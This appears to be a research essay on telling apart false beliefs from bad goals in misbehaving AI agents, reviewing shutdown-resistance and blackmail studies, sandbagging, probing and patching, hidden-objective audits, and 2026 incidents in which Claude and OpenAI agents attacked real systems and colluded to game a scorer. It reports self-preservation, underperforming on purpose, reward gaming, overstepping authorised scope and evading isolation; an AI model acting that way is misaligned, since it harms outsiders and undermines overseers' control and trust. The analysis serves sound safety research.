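Later work has not settled the matter. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported that a robot controlled by a language model resisted shutdown. In simulated trials, explicit instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication using o4-mini, asks whether resistance would return if the pressure to finish increased while the instructions stayed clear. Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task in which resisting did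 no serious harm, and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance to clarified instructions.

### Varying the threat and the goal separately

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" put models in a fictional company where they could do harm to protect themselves or their goals. In the best-known scenario, as Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 learned from emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude 4 then threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

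A model in this position may be protecting itself or the goal it was given. Anthropic therefore separately varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal and whether the company threatened to replace the model. According to *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, models sometimes used blackmail when they faced only the threat of replacement, and harmful behaviour continued when the prompts explicitly warned against it. This makes confusion about priorities a less convincing explanation here than in the maths task.

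Even so, if a model resorts to blackmail when the only threat is replacement, that doesn't show that it values its own survival, since it may resist only to make sure its work gets done. To test this, we have to assure the model that the work will get done without it, for example by making clear that its replacement will pursue the same goal equally well. If the model believed this and still resisted, its behaviour would be harder to explain without some attachment to its own continuation.

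Anthropic also compared runs in which Claude Opus 4 said the scenario was real with runs in which it said the scenario was a test. The model blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the first group and 6.5 per cent of the second. This might mean that the model behaves better when it thinks it is being watched, or that it takes fictional people less seriously, although the latter would normally lead to more blackmail. Anthropic did not choose which runs fell into which group, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A stronger test would change only the clues that make the scenario look real.

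Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which the model being tested could protect another AI model from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had a history of positive interactions with the other model. A separate Google DeepMind team had found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language. Overemphasis on the task is therefore a poor explanation for the result. But the models may still have believed that users would want the other model kept running, and to test that, researchers would have to tell them that users did not.

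### Changing one motive at a time

In 2026, researchers began to apply these methods to a wider range of misbehaviour. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked the language model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment for a company. The company's files showed that its main client used its product for surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi disclosed this to the investors in 65 per cent of runs, and in none when the researchers replaced this detail with something mundane.

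They then removed possible reasons for the disclosure one at a time. The disclosure rate fell to 35 per cent without the ethically troubling content, but only to 54 per cent without the risk to investors. But when asked to justify its edits, Kimi cited protecting investors in every case and ethics in 84 per cent, so its explanations were a poor guide to how much each reason mattered.

One of their tests includes the check on belief that we needed for A. The researchers added a statement that the company's operations were lawful, and Kimi often accepted this in its reasoning, which shows that the belief had changed. The disclosure rate fell only from 65 to 56 per cent, so they could conclude that legality was a minor reason for the disclosures.

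Singh and colleagues used a similar check on DeepSeek R1. The model found a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of itself, admitting that the copy had made an evaluation too easy to keep models out of autonomous weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9 per cent of runs, but in only 7.4 per cent when the note came from an employee. It might have been acting consistently with its earlier self, or it might just have found a note from itself more believable. But doubt about the note appeared in its reasoning at similar rates, 12.2 per cent for the earlier copy and 16.6 per cent for the employee, so they concluded that a difference in trust could not explain the effect.

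Some reasons show up only when stronger ones are absent. Moving the surveillance from Myanmar to Sweden lowered Kimi's disclosure rate from 65 to 59 per cent. After the researchers removed several other reasons for disclosing, the same change lowered it from 19 to 3 per cent.

The shutdown experiments may have the same problem. Google DeepMind told models that they would be wiped and replaced, but only alongside instructions so clear that the models always complied, so the test could have missed a weak preference for survival. Palisade found that models were much more likely to disobey when told they would never run again (CleanTechnica, 2025). Both results would make sense if the models slightly preferred to stay on, but acted on that preference only when the instructions left room for it. Palisade's warning might also have made the scenario seem more like a puzzle, so we would have to check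 how the models interpreted it.

*How to design environments for understanding model motives*, a companion piece by Singh and Kroiz's team, re-examines an apparent case of self-preservation. DeepSeek R1 read that it would lose some of its abilities and not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent on an arithmetic test. It scored 50 per cent or less in 60.5 per cent of runs, although it could have got nearly everything right. Judging by its reasoning, it seemed to think the user wanted a low score. When the researchers made the user's intentions clearer, R1's rate of low scores fell to 4.2 per cent, and o3's fell from 31.6 per cent to 0.

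The researchers attribute the low scores entirely to confusion. But their changes also made the warning about high scores less prominent, by moving it into a longer document, under a note that models were not meant to see it. The document still made clear that the policy applied, but R1 may have both understood the user better and thought less about the threat. In the comments on *Why did my model do that?*, one author regrets stating the conclusion so strongly for o3, whose full reasoning they could not read.

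All these tests are harder to interpret when an agent can tell that it is being tested. A good agent and a bad one may then behave identically in every test and differently elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that, in this situation, good behaviour in a finite set of tests cannot show which kind of agent we have. Singh and colleagues distinguish an agent that only notices that a situation looks artificial from one that works out what the test is measuring, since only the second knows how to pass. Kimi disclosed the surveillance about equally often whether or not it mentioned that it might be in a test. This suggests that suspecting a test had little effect on whether Kimi disclosed the surveillance, provided that it writes down its suspicions when it has them.

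## Reading beliefs from inside the agent

An agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, and when asked about its beliefs it may give whatever answer it expects to be safest. Investigators can record every number that a software agent computes, so they can also try to read its beliefs from those numbers. They decode what the agent represents about its situation and work out which action would be best if that representation were true. If the agent took that action and it was wrong given the facts, this suggests a false belief.

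Suppose we could decode *p*, the agent's estimate of the chance that it would destroy the only copy, from an agent that deleted the folder. If *p* was 0.95, deleting was the best choice only for an agent with an *h* below about 0.32, so the fault lies in the agent's weights or its planner, not in a mistake about backups. If *p* was 0.05, the agent was mistaken about backups, but its goal could still be bad. Deleting was then the best choice for any *h* below 6, which includes both A's weight of 2 and B's weight of 0.1, so the agent might have deleted the folder even if it had known the truth.

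### Probes and patching

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. It revises these lists in a series of steps called layers, then uses the result to predict the next token.

A probe is a small, separate model that learns to recover some fact from another model's activations. To build one that detects walls in a maze, researchers run a language model on many mazes, record its activations, and train the probe to tell from them which squares are walls. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares probing to working out from a brain scan whether somebody believes a claim.

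A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether it does. Researchers run the model on two mazes with the goal in different places, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the model's move changes to suit the maze the activations came from.

Chalmers relates these methods to two philosophical criteria for what an internal state represents. Under the first, a state represents what it carries information about. Under the second, what it represents depends on how the system uses it. He reports that philosophers increasingly appeal to both. A 2023 experiment met both criteria. Researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read the pieces' positions from its activations. When they altered the activations so that a black piece read as white, the network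 chose moves that suited a board with a white piece there.

### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues applied the whole procedure to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text, with instructions to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, and chose one move at a time. The grids were between 7 and 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes.

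The model could always see the whole grid, so any false belief had to come from how it processed the text. The researchers had also tried hiding parts of the grid, which is closer to the position of a coding agent that has not looked at the backups. With parts hidden, the model ran into walls and headed for known dead ends, and even the more advanced GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced its steps needlessly. The researchers left that version for later work because they could not tell poor ability from a lack of interest in the goal.

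The probe received the activations from just before the model began its written reasoning, together with the coordinates of one square. It classified the square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produced a map of the grid as the model seemed to represent it. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and 75.7 per cent in grids 11 squares wide. A simpler, linear probe identified only 39.1 per cent on those grids, which suggests that the model stores the information in a complicated form.

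The maps were blurry. The probe usually labelled the agent's true square correctly, but it also placed the agent in several neighbouring squares, and it did the same with the goal. The single most likely square for each was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in the largest grids. The probe was worse at recovering walls.

They then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average across the five grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the true grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

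We can check this conclusion using their results for the largest grids, which were 15 squares wide. There, 78.7 per cent of moves were right in the true grid, so 213 of every 1,000 were wrong. The "recovery" figure is 60.1 per cent, so about 128 of those 213 moves were right on the decoded map. According to an appendix, 61.1 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the true grid, which comes to about 131 of every 1,000 moves overall.

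| Moves per 1,000 in the largest grids | Right on the decoded map | Wrong on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the true grid | 656 | 131 |
| Wrong in the true grid | 128 | 85 |

If the decoded map showed what the model believed, and the model was trying to reach the goal, it should rarely have made a move that was wrong on the map but right in reality, because such a move would have to be a lucky error. But it made 131 of these moves, slightly more than the 128 mistakes that the map explains, which were wrong in reality but right on the map. In the smallest grids, for every 1,000 moves, the map explains about 13 mistakes and wrongly predicts about 86. Across all sizes, the true grid accounts for 86.9 per cent of the model's moves, and the decoded map accounts for 82.5 per cent.

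### Whose mistake is on the map?

We can easily mistake the probe's errors for the agent's. Suppose the goal is directly above the agent, so moving up is the only good move, but the agent carelessly moves right. If the probe places the goal one square too far to the right, moving right is also a good move on the decoded map, and we record a false belief that the agent never had.

To find out how often this happens, we could repeat the calculation with maps on which we move the agent and the goal at random by similar distances. If those maps explained nearly as many mistakes, we would have learned little from the probe about what the model believed. The paper reports no such comparison. Using the map to predict which wrong move the agent will make would also help, since a probe's random errors could not predict that reliably.

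Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoded maps do worse than the true grid because choosing a single square hides the model's uncertainty. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But more candidates give each move more chances to be right, so some of this improvement would appear even if the candidates were unrelated to the model's beliefs.

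The model may also have acted on something other than what the probe read. The text of the grid was still in its input while it reasoned, so it could consult the grid again before choosing a move. Maps read from its activations were about 75 per cent accurate before the reasoning and about 60 per cent after it. But a second probe, trained to predict the model's next move, was right 41.5 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

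The decoded maps explain the model's mistakes least often in mazes, where it made the most. A third of its moves there were wrong, and only 37.4 per cent of those would have been right on the decoded map. In grids with few walls, where the model made few mistakes, the figure was 88.4 per cent. The share may be lower in mazes because a maze leaves only one route, so a small error about the goal's position often doesn't change the best move. The probe also recovers walls poorly, which would matter most in a maze.

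Patching should have shown whether the model used the information that the probe found. The researchers made pairs of grids with the agent or the goal in different places and no move that was right in both. They then copied activations from one run into the other at one of three layers, and the model's move did not change in any of 456 attempts. When they copied the activations at every layer at once, the move always changed. In another 144 attempts, the same move was right in both grids and the model's move never changed, so patching had not simply disrupted the model.

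Patching worked only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the model gave its move. Replacing everything the model has computed about one grid with what it computed about another more or less shows it the other grid, and replacing everything just before it answers comes close to copying the answer. We can't tell from either result where the model keeps its belief about the goal's position, or whether it keeps one in the form the probe decoded. Arghal and colleagues think the information is spread over many layers, and they describe the causal link between representation and behaviour as an open challenge.

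### The useless key

The same study included the test in which the model picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs. About 97 per cent of the model's moves in that test were optimal, but 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another version, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent in identical grids without a key.

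This behaviour could also come from habit, rather than from a desire for keys or a belief that they help. The researchers suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games and did not always suppress this association. The instructions could also have misled the model, since they explained how keys open doors and included the sentence "You must pick up the key before you can open the door". If the model took this as an order to pick up the key, it had a false situational belief about its task.

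A probe might have shown whether the model represented a door where there was none, but the researchers' probe had no categories for keys or doors. We could instead tell the model that the grid has no doors. If it then stopped collecting keys, it probably had a false belief. If it carried on, we would still have to distinguish a desire for keys from a habit. The version with two routes shows at most a weak preference for keys, because the route with the key may not take any extra steps.

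### When a decoded state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief, all of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent answers when we rephrase, negate or combine sentences.
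- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when producing its output.

Accuracy alone is not enough to trust a probe, because a probe can learn something that merely accompanies the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein retested a method that had scored well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". On a set of common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added statements containing "not". A probe for the belief that a folder has a backup might likewise respond to any mention of backups, including a note that none exists. The probe would then make an agent that knew the truth look like A.

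The accuracy standard makes false beliefs hard to find, because researchers train a probe by comparing its answers with the facts. This pushes the probe towards the truth even where the model is mistaken. A probe that recovered every grid perfectly would never reveal a false belief. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend checking that a method works on settled facts before using it to look for errors. For the folder, we could train the probe on cases where the agent had just read the backup records and clearly knew whether another copy existed, then apply it to the disputed case.

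The grid probe meets some of these standards better than others. It is fairly accurate and works on grids of different sizes, although nobody knows whether it would work on anything besides grids. Its output is less coherent, because it often puts the agent in several places at once. The evidence that the model uses the decoded representation is weak, since patching single layers had no effect.

Use matters most for diagnosis. If we could change a belief from the inside, we could run the test for A and B without sending the agent a message. We would alter the activations so that the agent represented the folder as the only copy, then see whether it still deleted the folder. B would have less reason to suspect that someone was watching, because it would have read nothing unusual.

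Current methods may not change beliefs so cleanly. Chalmers describes an older experiment that edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it, so the edit affected more than one sentence. But when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, it did not name the Eiffel Tower. If an edit to the belief about backups were equally incomplete, A might still delete the folder, and we would wrongly conclude that it did not care.

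### Looking for goals

In the grid study, the researchers assumed the model's goal and decoded only its beliefs. The probe found the position of the goal square, but a model that wanted to avoid that square would also have to represent where it was. When the researchers counted a move as right on the decoded map, they assumed the model wanted to reach that square by the shortest route.

Chalmers argues that we need to find out which attitude a system has towards a proposition as well as which proposition it represents. A system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may have one as its goal. As a long-term aim, he proposes "thought logging", a system that would record an AI's important goals and judgements as they occur. His example log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain move will win, and the resulting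 goal of making that move. These are an end, a means-end belief and an instrumental goal. For the folder, the log would also have to record how much weight the agent gives to the owner's loss.

He sees no obvious way to extend probes to goals. Researchers can train a probe for walls because they know where the walls are, but to train one for goals they would need agents whose goals they already knew. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that researchers would also have to decide how specifically to define a goal before looking for it. Researchers can get around the lack of known goals by giving a model a goal or behaviour themselves and then seeing whether somebody else can find it.

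In a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams of people examined a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. Three teams found the objective. Later that year, Trenton Bricken and colleagues made such tests repeatable by replacing the teams with language-model agents. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or agreeing with users who are wrong. The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any of them described the behaviour.

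With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. It used a second language model to write many varied text openings for the model under investigation to continue. A related tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation. One model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to test.

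Tools that examined or altered activations helped less. On the models that were easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. One of these tools, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into features that often correspond to recognisable topics. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it raised successes from 1 to 8 out of 16. On another, which cheated on programming tests, it found features about competitive programming, but the investigator still failed to work out what the model was doing.

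These results depend on a fairly weak investigator and on behaviours that researchers implanted, which may be easier to detect than ones that arise by accident. Even a successful audit usually reveals a behaviour without explaining it. For example, a model that agrees with mistaken users may want their approval, or it may believe the users know better than it does.

The way the researchers implanted the behaviours may have affected this explanation. They trained some models on example conversations that showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described a model with that behaviour. The models trained on documents may act partly on a belief about themselves, while those trained on conversations may have acquired a habit or a goal. The investigator found the behaviour much more easily in the models trained on documents. If the difference in training did produce different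 causes, current methods may be better at finding behaviour that comes from a model's beliefs than from its goals.

### Could not, or would not

An agent that does a task badly can also seem to lack a goal when it only lacks ability. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how readily a model uses the abilities it has. They estimate a model's ability at each part of a task, calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compare this with how well it actually does. Most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed.

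We could use this to investigate why an agent failed to check its beliefs. Suppose an agent reads backup records correctly 95 per cent of the time when that is its only task. During a cleanup of 100 folders, it should then be able to classify about 95 correctly. If it classifies only 60 correctly because it stops consulting the records, it could have avoided most of its false beliefs about the other 40 by checking.

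This would count against A's explanation, since checking was worth up to 0.085 to A. But an agent might also stop looking because it thinks the records are out of date, or because its planner drops the check during a long job. A shortfall shows that the agent did not use its full ability on the task as we defined it, but does not show whether it wanted something else.

### What the agent says about itself

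Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, in easily readable text that sometimes includes both a goal and a belief about how to achieve it. Chalmers warns that this text may misrepresent what goes on inside the model and will probably leave out important beliefs and goals. He cites a 2023 study in which models often gave false accounts of why they answered as they did. In 2026, Kimi K2.5's explanations were still a poor guide to why it had told investors about a company's links to surveillance.

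The reasoning can still affect what the model does. In the grid study, the model's next move became much easier to predict from its activations after it had reasoned. Reasoning before an action therefore has an advantage over an explanation the agent gives afterwards, which cannot have contributed to the action.

An agent's excuse is usually weaker evidence than an admission. Suppose we think a mistaken agent and an indifferent one are equally likely, and after the deletion the agent tells us it thought it was in a test area. If a mistaken agent would say this 90 per cent of the time and an indifferent one 70 per cent, because people commonly give that excuse, the probability of a mistake rises only from 0.50 to 0.56. Suppose instead that the agent wrote, before deleting the folder, that no other copy existed but that deletion was quicker. If an indifferent agent would write this 20 per cent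 of the time and a mistaken one 1 per cent, the probability of indifference rises from 0.50 to 0.95. We learn less if the agent says nothing, since an indifferent agent might never mention the loss.

Training can make models more willing to admit things. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and then admitted it when asked. They then gave the model longer tasks with a secret second objective. In one, it had to organise a day trip while also sending the user's location to an outside email address, and it was instructed to keep this confidential.

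Before the extra training, the model always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted to having one, and it falsely confessed in no more than 1 per cent of cases. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of accusations that are correct, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered 28 to 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, the model revealed just as much when it also had an innocent cover story.

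Questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden objectives. Li and colleagues think this is partly because some of the objectives, such as booking only one expensive airline, were undesirable without being obviously harmful. A question about harm might also work poorly on an agent like B, because it thinks the owner's loss is trivial. We would learn more by asking what it expected to happen to the folder.

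The model's reports also matched its instructions, whether or not it had carried them out. It completed its secret objective in 45 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the task, but reported having the objective in nearly all runs. The reports are therefore poor evidence of what the model did. They are also limited evidence of its goals, because it could answer from its instructions, and an agent that acquired a bad goal in training would have no instructions describing that goal.

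Models can sometimes report behaviour acquired in training. The models in *AuditBench* often confessed when asked directly, until Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. Models trained on documents about themselves confessed more readily than those trained on examples, perhaps because they were repeating what they had read. When the researchers altered activations to make the models more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent.

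## Diagnosing two incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. We can attempt a diagnosis in both cases because investigators have published enough about what the models wrote and did.

### Claude models that left their simulation

Anthropic uses "capture the flag" exercises to measure how well its models can attack computer systems. The model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The prompts described the environment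 as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | That the company was real and, in two runs, that it must therefore be part of the exercise | Continued the attack in all four runs |
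| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | That publishing its malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but that it was in a simulation | Published the software, which 15 real systems installed |
| An internal research model (one run) | For most of the run, that its targets were simulated, and later that the one it had broken into was real | Stopped the attack |

Mythos 5 had poor grounds for concluding that its environment was staged. It did not recognise the authorities that certified its connections as secure, although they were genuine, and it took a date in 2026 as proof. When outside scanners installed its software, it assumed they were scripted parts of the exercise.

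In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models had mostly believed that the real systems were simulated. But at least four explanations are possible:

- The model believed that its target was simulated.
- It knew that the target was real but believed that attacking it was part of the exercise.
- It gave little weight to harming outsiders.
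- It wanted to finish, and this led it to believe whatever allowed it to carry on.

A wish to damage real companies is a poor explanation for the models' behavior, because in every run they stuck to searching for the flag and never tried to hide what they had done.

The internal model's decision to stop suggests that it had been mistaken, since an agent that doesn't mind harming outsiders has no reason to stop when it learns that its target is real. Opus 4.7's decision to continue is harder to interpret. As in the folder example, suppose that the model attacks when *p* × *h* is below 0.3, where *p* is now its estimate of the chance that the attack will harm somebody outside the exercise, and *h* is the weight it gives to that harm. Opus 4.7 could have given this harm a lot of weight and still attacked if it was nearly sure that the company was part of the exercise. We therefore can't tell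 how much it cared about the harm until we know how sure it was of that.

### What Anthropic found when it changed the evidence

By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had added motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions as explanations alongside the operational failure. In September, Anthropic withdrew the July verdict in a longer assessment, acknowledging that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic now blames "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and "recklessness", in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

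Much of the new evidence comes from intervention tests, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in its transcript, edited what it could see, and checked whether it still attacked.

Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when it was given clues that nobody had authorised it. This is what we would expect if it had been mistaken about permission. As with the message about the folder, we would want a comparison clue that mentions the company but not permission, in case the model was only reacting to a hint that somebody was watching. Opus 4.7 had assumed it was allowed to attack the company because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the name matched. It almost never questioned or tested this assumption. An agent that cared a lot about outsiders should have checked, so the best diagnosis is that Opus 4.7 falsely believed it had permission and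 cared too little to find out.

Mythos 5, by contrast, did not meaningfully change what it did when there were stronger signs that the internet was real, although it became more willing to acknowledge that it might cause real harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the stronger signs raised its *p* to 0.5, it would have continued only if its *h* was below 0.6. It would have stopped at a *p* of 1 only if its *h* was above 0.3. On those figures, it gave some weight to avoiding harm to outsiders, but less than to finishing. If the signs raised *p* only to 0.1, however, its *h* could have been almost 3. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could show separate copies evidence of each strength and ask how likely they think real harm is.

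Several other findings suggest that Mythos 5's stated belief was not why it continued. When it saw signs that it was on the real internet, it sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. This was a reason to expect the step to help it finish, but it didn't show that the step would be harmless. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Measurements of its activations weakly suggested that its writing was sometimes more confident than its internal state.

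Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual outputs the model had received during the attack, without anything that came before. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a summary of the assessment, reports that the fresh copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the attack, Mythos 5 had recognised the outputs as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. It attributed them to the simulation in 72 per cent and ignored the question of whether they were real in 27 per cent.

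Mythos 5 could evidently recognise a real system. But the fresh copies had not seen the prompt, and a reasonable agent would give some weight to being told in its prompt that the environment was simulated. Suppose the prompt made it 99 per cent sure of this, and each revealing output was four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After four independent outputs, the odds that the internet was real would be 4⁴ to 99, or 256 to 99, a probability of about 0.72. The attack produced far more than four outputs, so trust in the prompt is unlikely to explain the whole gap. It may still explain a good part of the gap, because outputs from the same environment are not independent and, as Anthropic noted in July, designers of these exercises often include realistic details.

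A better comparison would keep the prompt and the whole history but remove the agent's motive for believing it is in a simulation. We could tell some copies of the agent that the exercise is over, leave others looking for the flag, and ask both groups whether the internet they had reached was real. If the copies still looking for the flag said "simulated" much more often, the wish to finish was probably distorting their belief.

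Replaying the incident in a simulation can't show whether the model had bad goals or mistaken beliefs. When Anthropic tried it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A model that would never knowingly harm an outsider could do the same.

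On the evidence so far, the diagnosis of Mythos 5 is mixed. It probably believed, at least some of the time, that it was in a simulation, but it held this belief despite strong evidence against it and gave too little weight to the chance that it was wrong. Clearer labels alone would therefore be a poor fix. Anthropic could not find a single cause in the model's training, but found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

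The internal model's decision to stop was also weaker evidence than it first seemed. The model had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. When researchers reran it from points in its transcript, it kept attacking in most of the new runs, so Anthropic suggests that the original stop may have been luck. The luck could have been in noticing that the target was real, or in stopping after it noticed. We can distinguish these possibilities by looking only at the reruns in which the model writes that the target is real. If it nearly always stops in those, its fault is a false belief that it is slow to correct. If it often continues, it also has a bad goal or a faulty step from its goal to its actions.

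This account comes entirely from Anthropic, which has an interest in blaming a misconfiguration rather than its model. The July verdict therefore deserved some suspicion, and the September one is more credible because it is less flattering to the company. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so others can check its analysis, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently. The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet examined that case as closely.

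### OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to obtain a flag by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. OpenAI let two members of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study what the agents had done and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

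Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. Because they had read the ExploitGym paper, they believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for getting the flags this way. But OpenAI had not included that check, so any of them could have got full marks by submitting the calculated flag.

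The agents wanted a passing score and falsely believed that they had to fool the scorer to get it. That belief gave them a reason to find out how the scorer worked, and they thought that breaking into Hugging Face might give them clues.

To check that this was the main motive, Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason they gave:

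| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the most common reasons, so we can't tell from the counts alone which mattered more. GPT-5.6 Sol also picked a primary motive for each agent, choosing understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they note that an agent might have wanted the records for reasons other than copying a solution.

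The circumstances support their conclusion better than the labels do. Many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so they would not have expected to find one to steal. The attack also grew out of earlier projects to fool the scorer. An intervention test could provide stronger evidence by guaranteeing one outcome at a time, as in Ward and colleagues' test of intention. We could give some agents the scorer's code and others a set of solutions, then see which group stopped targeting Hugging Face. But OpenAI had deactivated the internal model after the incident, so the investigators could not query it.

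### Whether the agents knew

An agent that attacks to understand a scorer may be misinformed about whether it has permission, or it may not care. To tell which, we also have to know what the agents believed about the attack itself.

Wijk and colleagues searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that the agents knew their conduct was unwanted. They often found agents writing that it was unwanted, and found none concluding that the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

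For these agents, we can largely rule out a false belief about permission, though that was the best explanation for Opus 4.7. We can't be as sure about all 700, since the samples were small and an agent may know something without writing it down.

Some agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. A researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. This could explain why they joined the attack so readily, but an agent that follows other agents even as it writes that the user has not authorised the attack still gives little weight to the user's permission.

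Some agents also risked ruining their own task to gather information for the others, which suggests that they may not have wanted only to pass. However, several of them thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the calculated flag, so they would have had little to lose. We could test whether helping had become a goal in itself by giving an agent that can still pass a choice between passing and helping the others.

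One agent refused to join. It concluded that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, and decided to avoid what it called malicious activity. Its refusal shows that an agent in this test could recognise the harm and decline to take part. This weakens the argument that the others attacked because nothing in their situation revealed what was wrong. But this is a single case, and the agent may have seen the attack as somebody else's wrongdoing instead of a project it had been invited to join. To check, we could give copies of the agent the same facts and vary only whether the message describes the attackers as peers or strangers.

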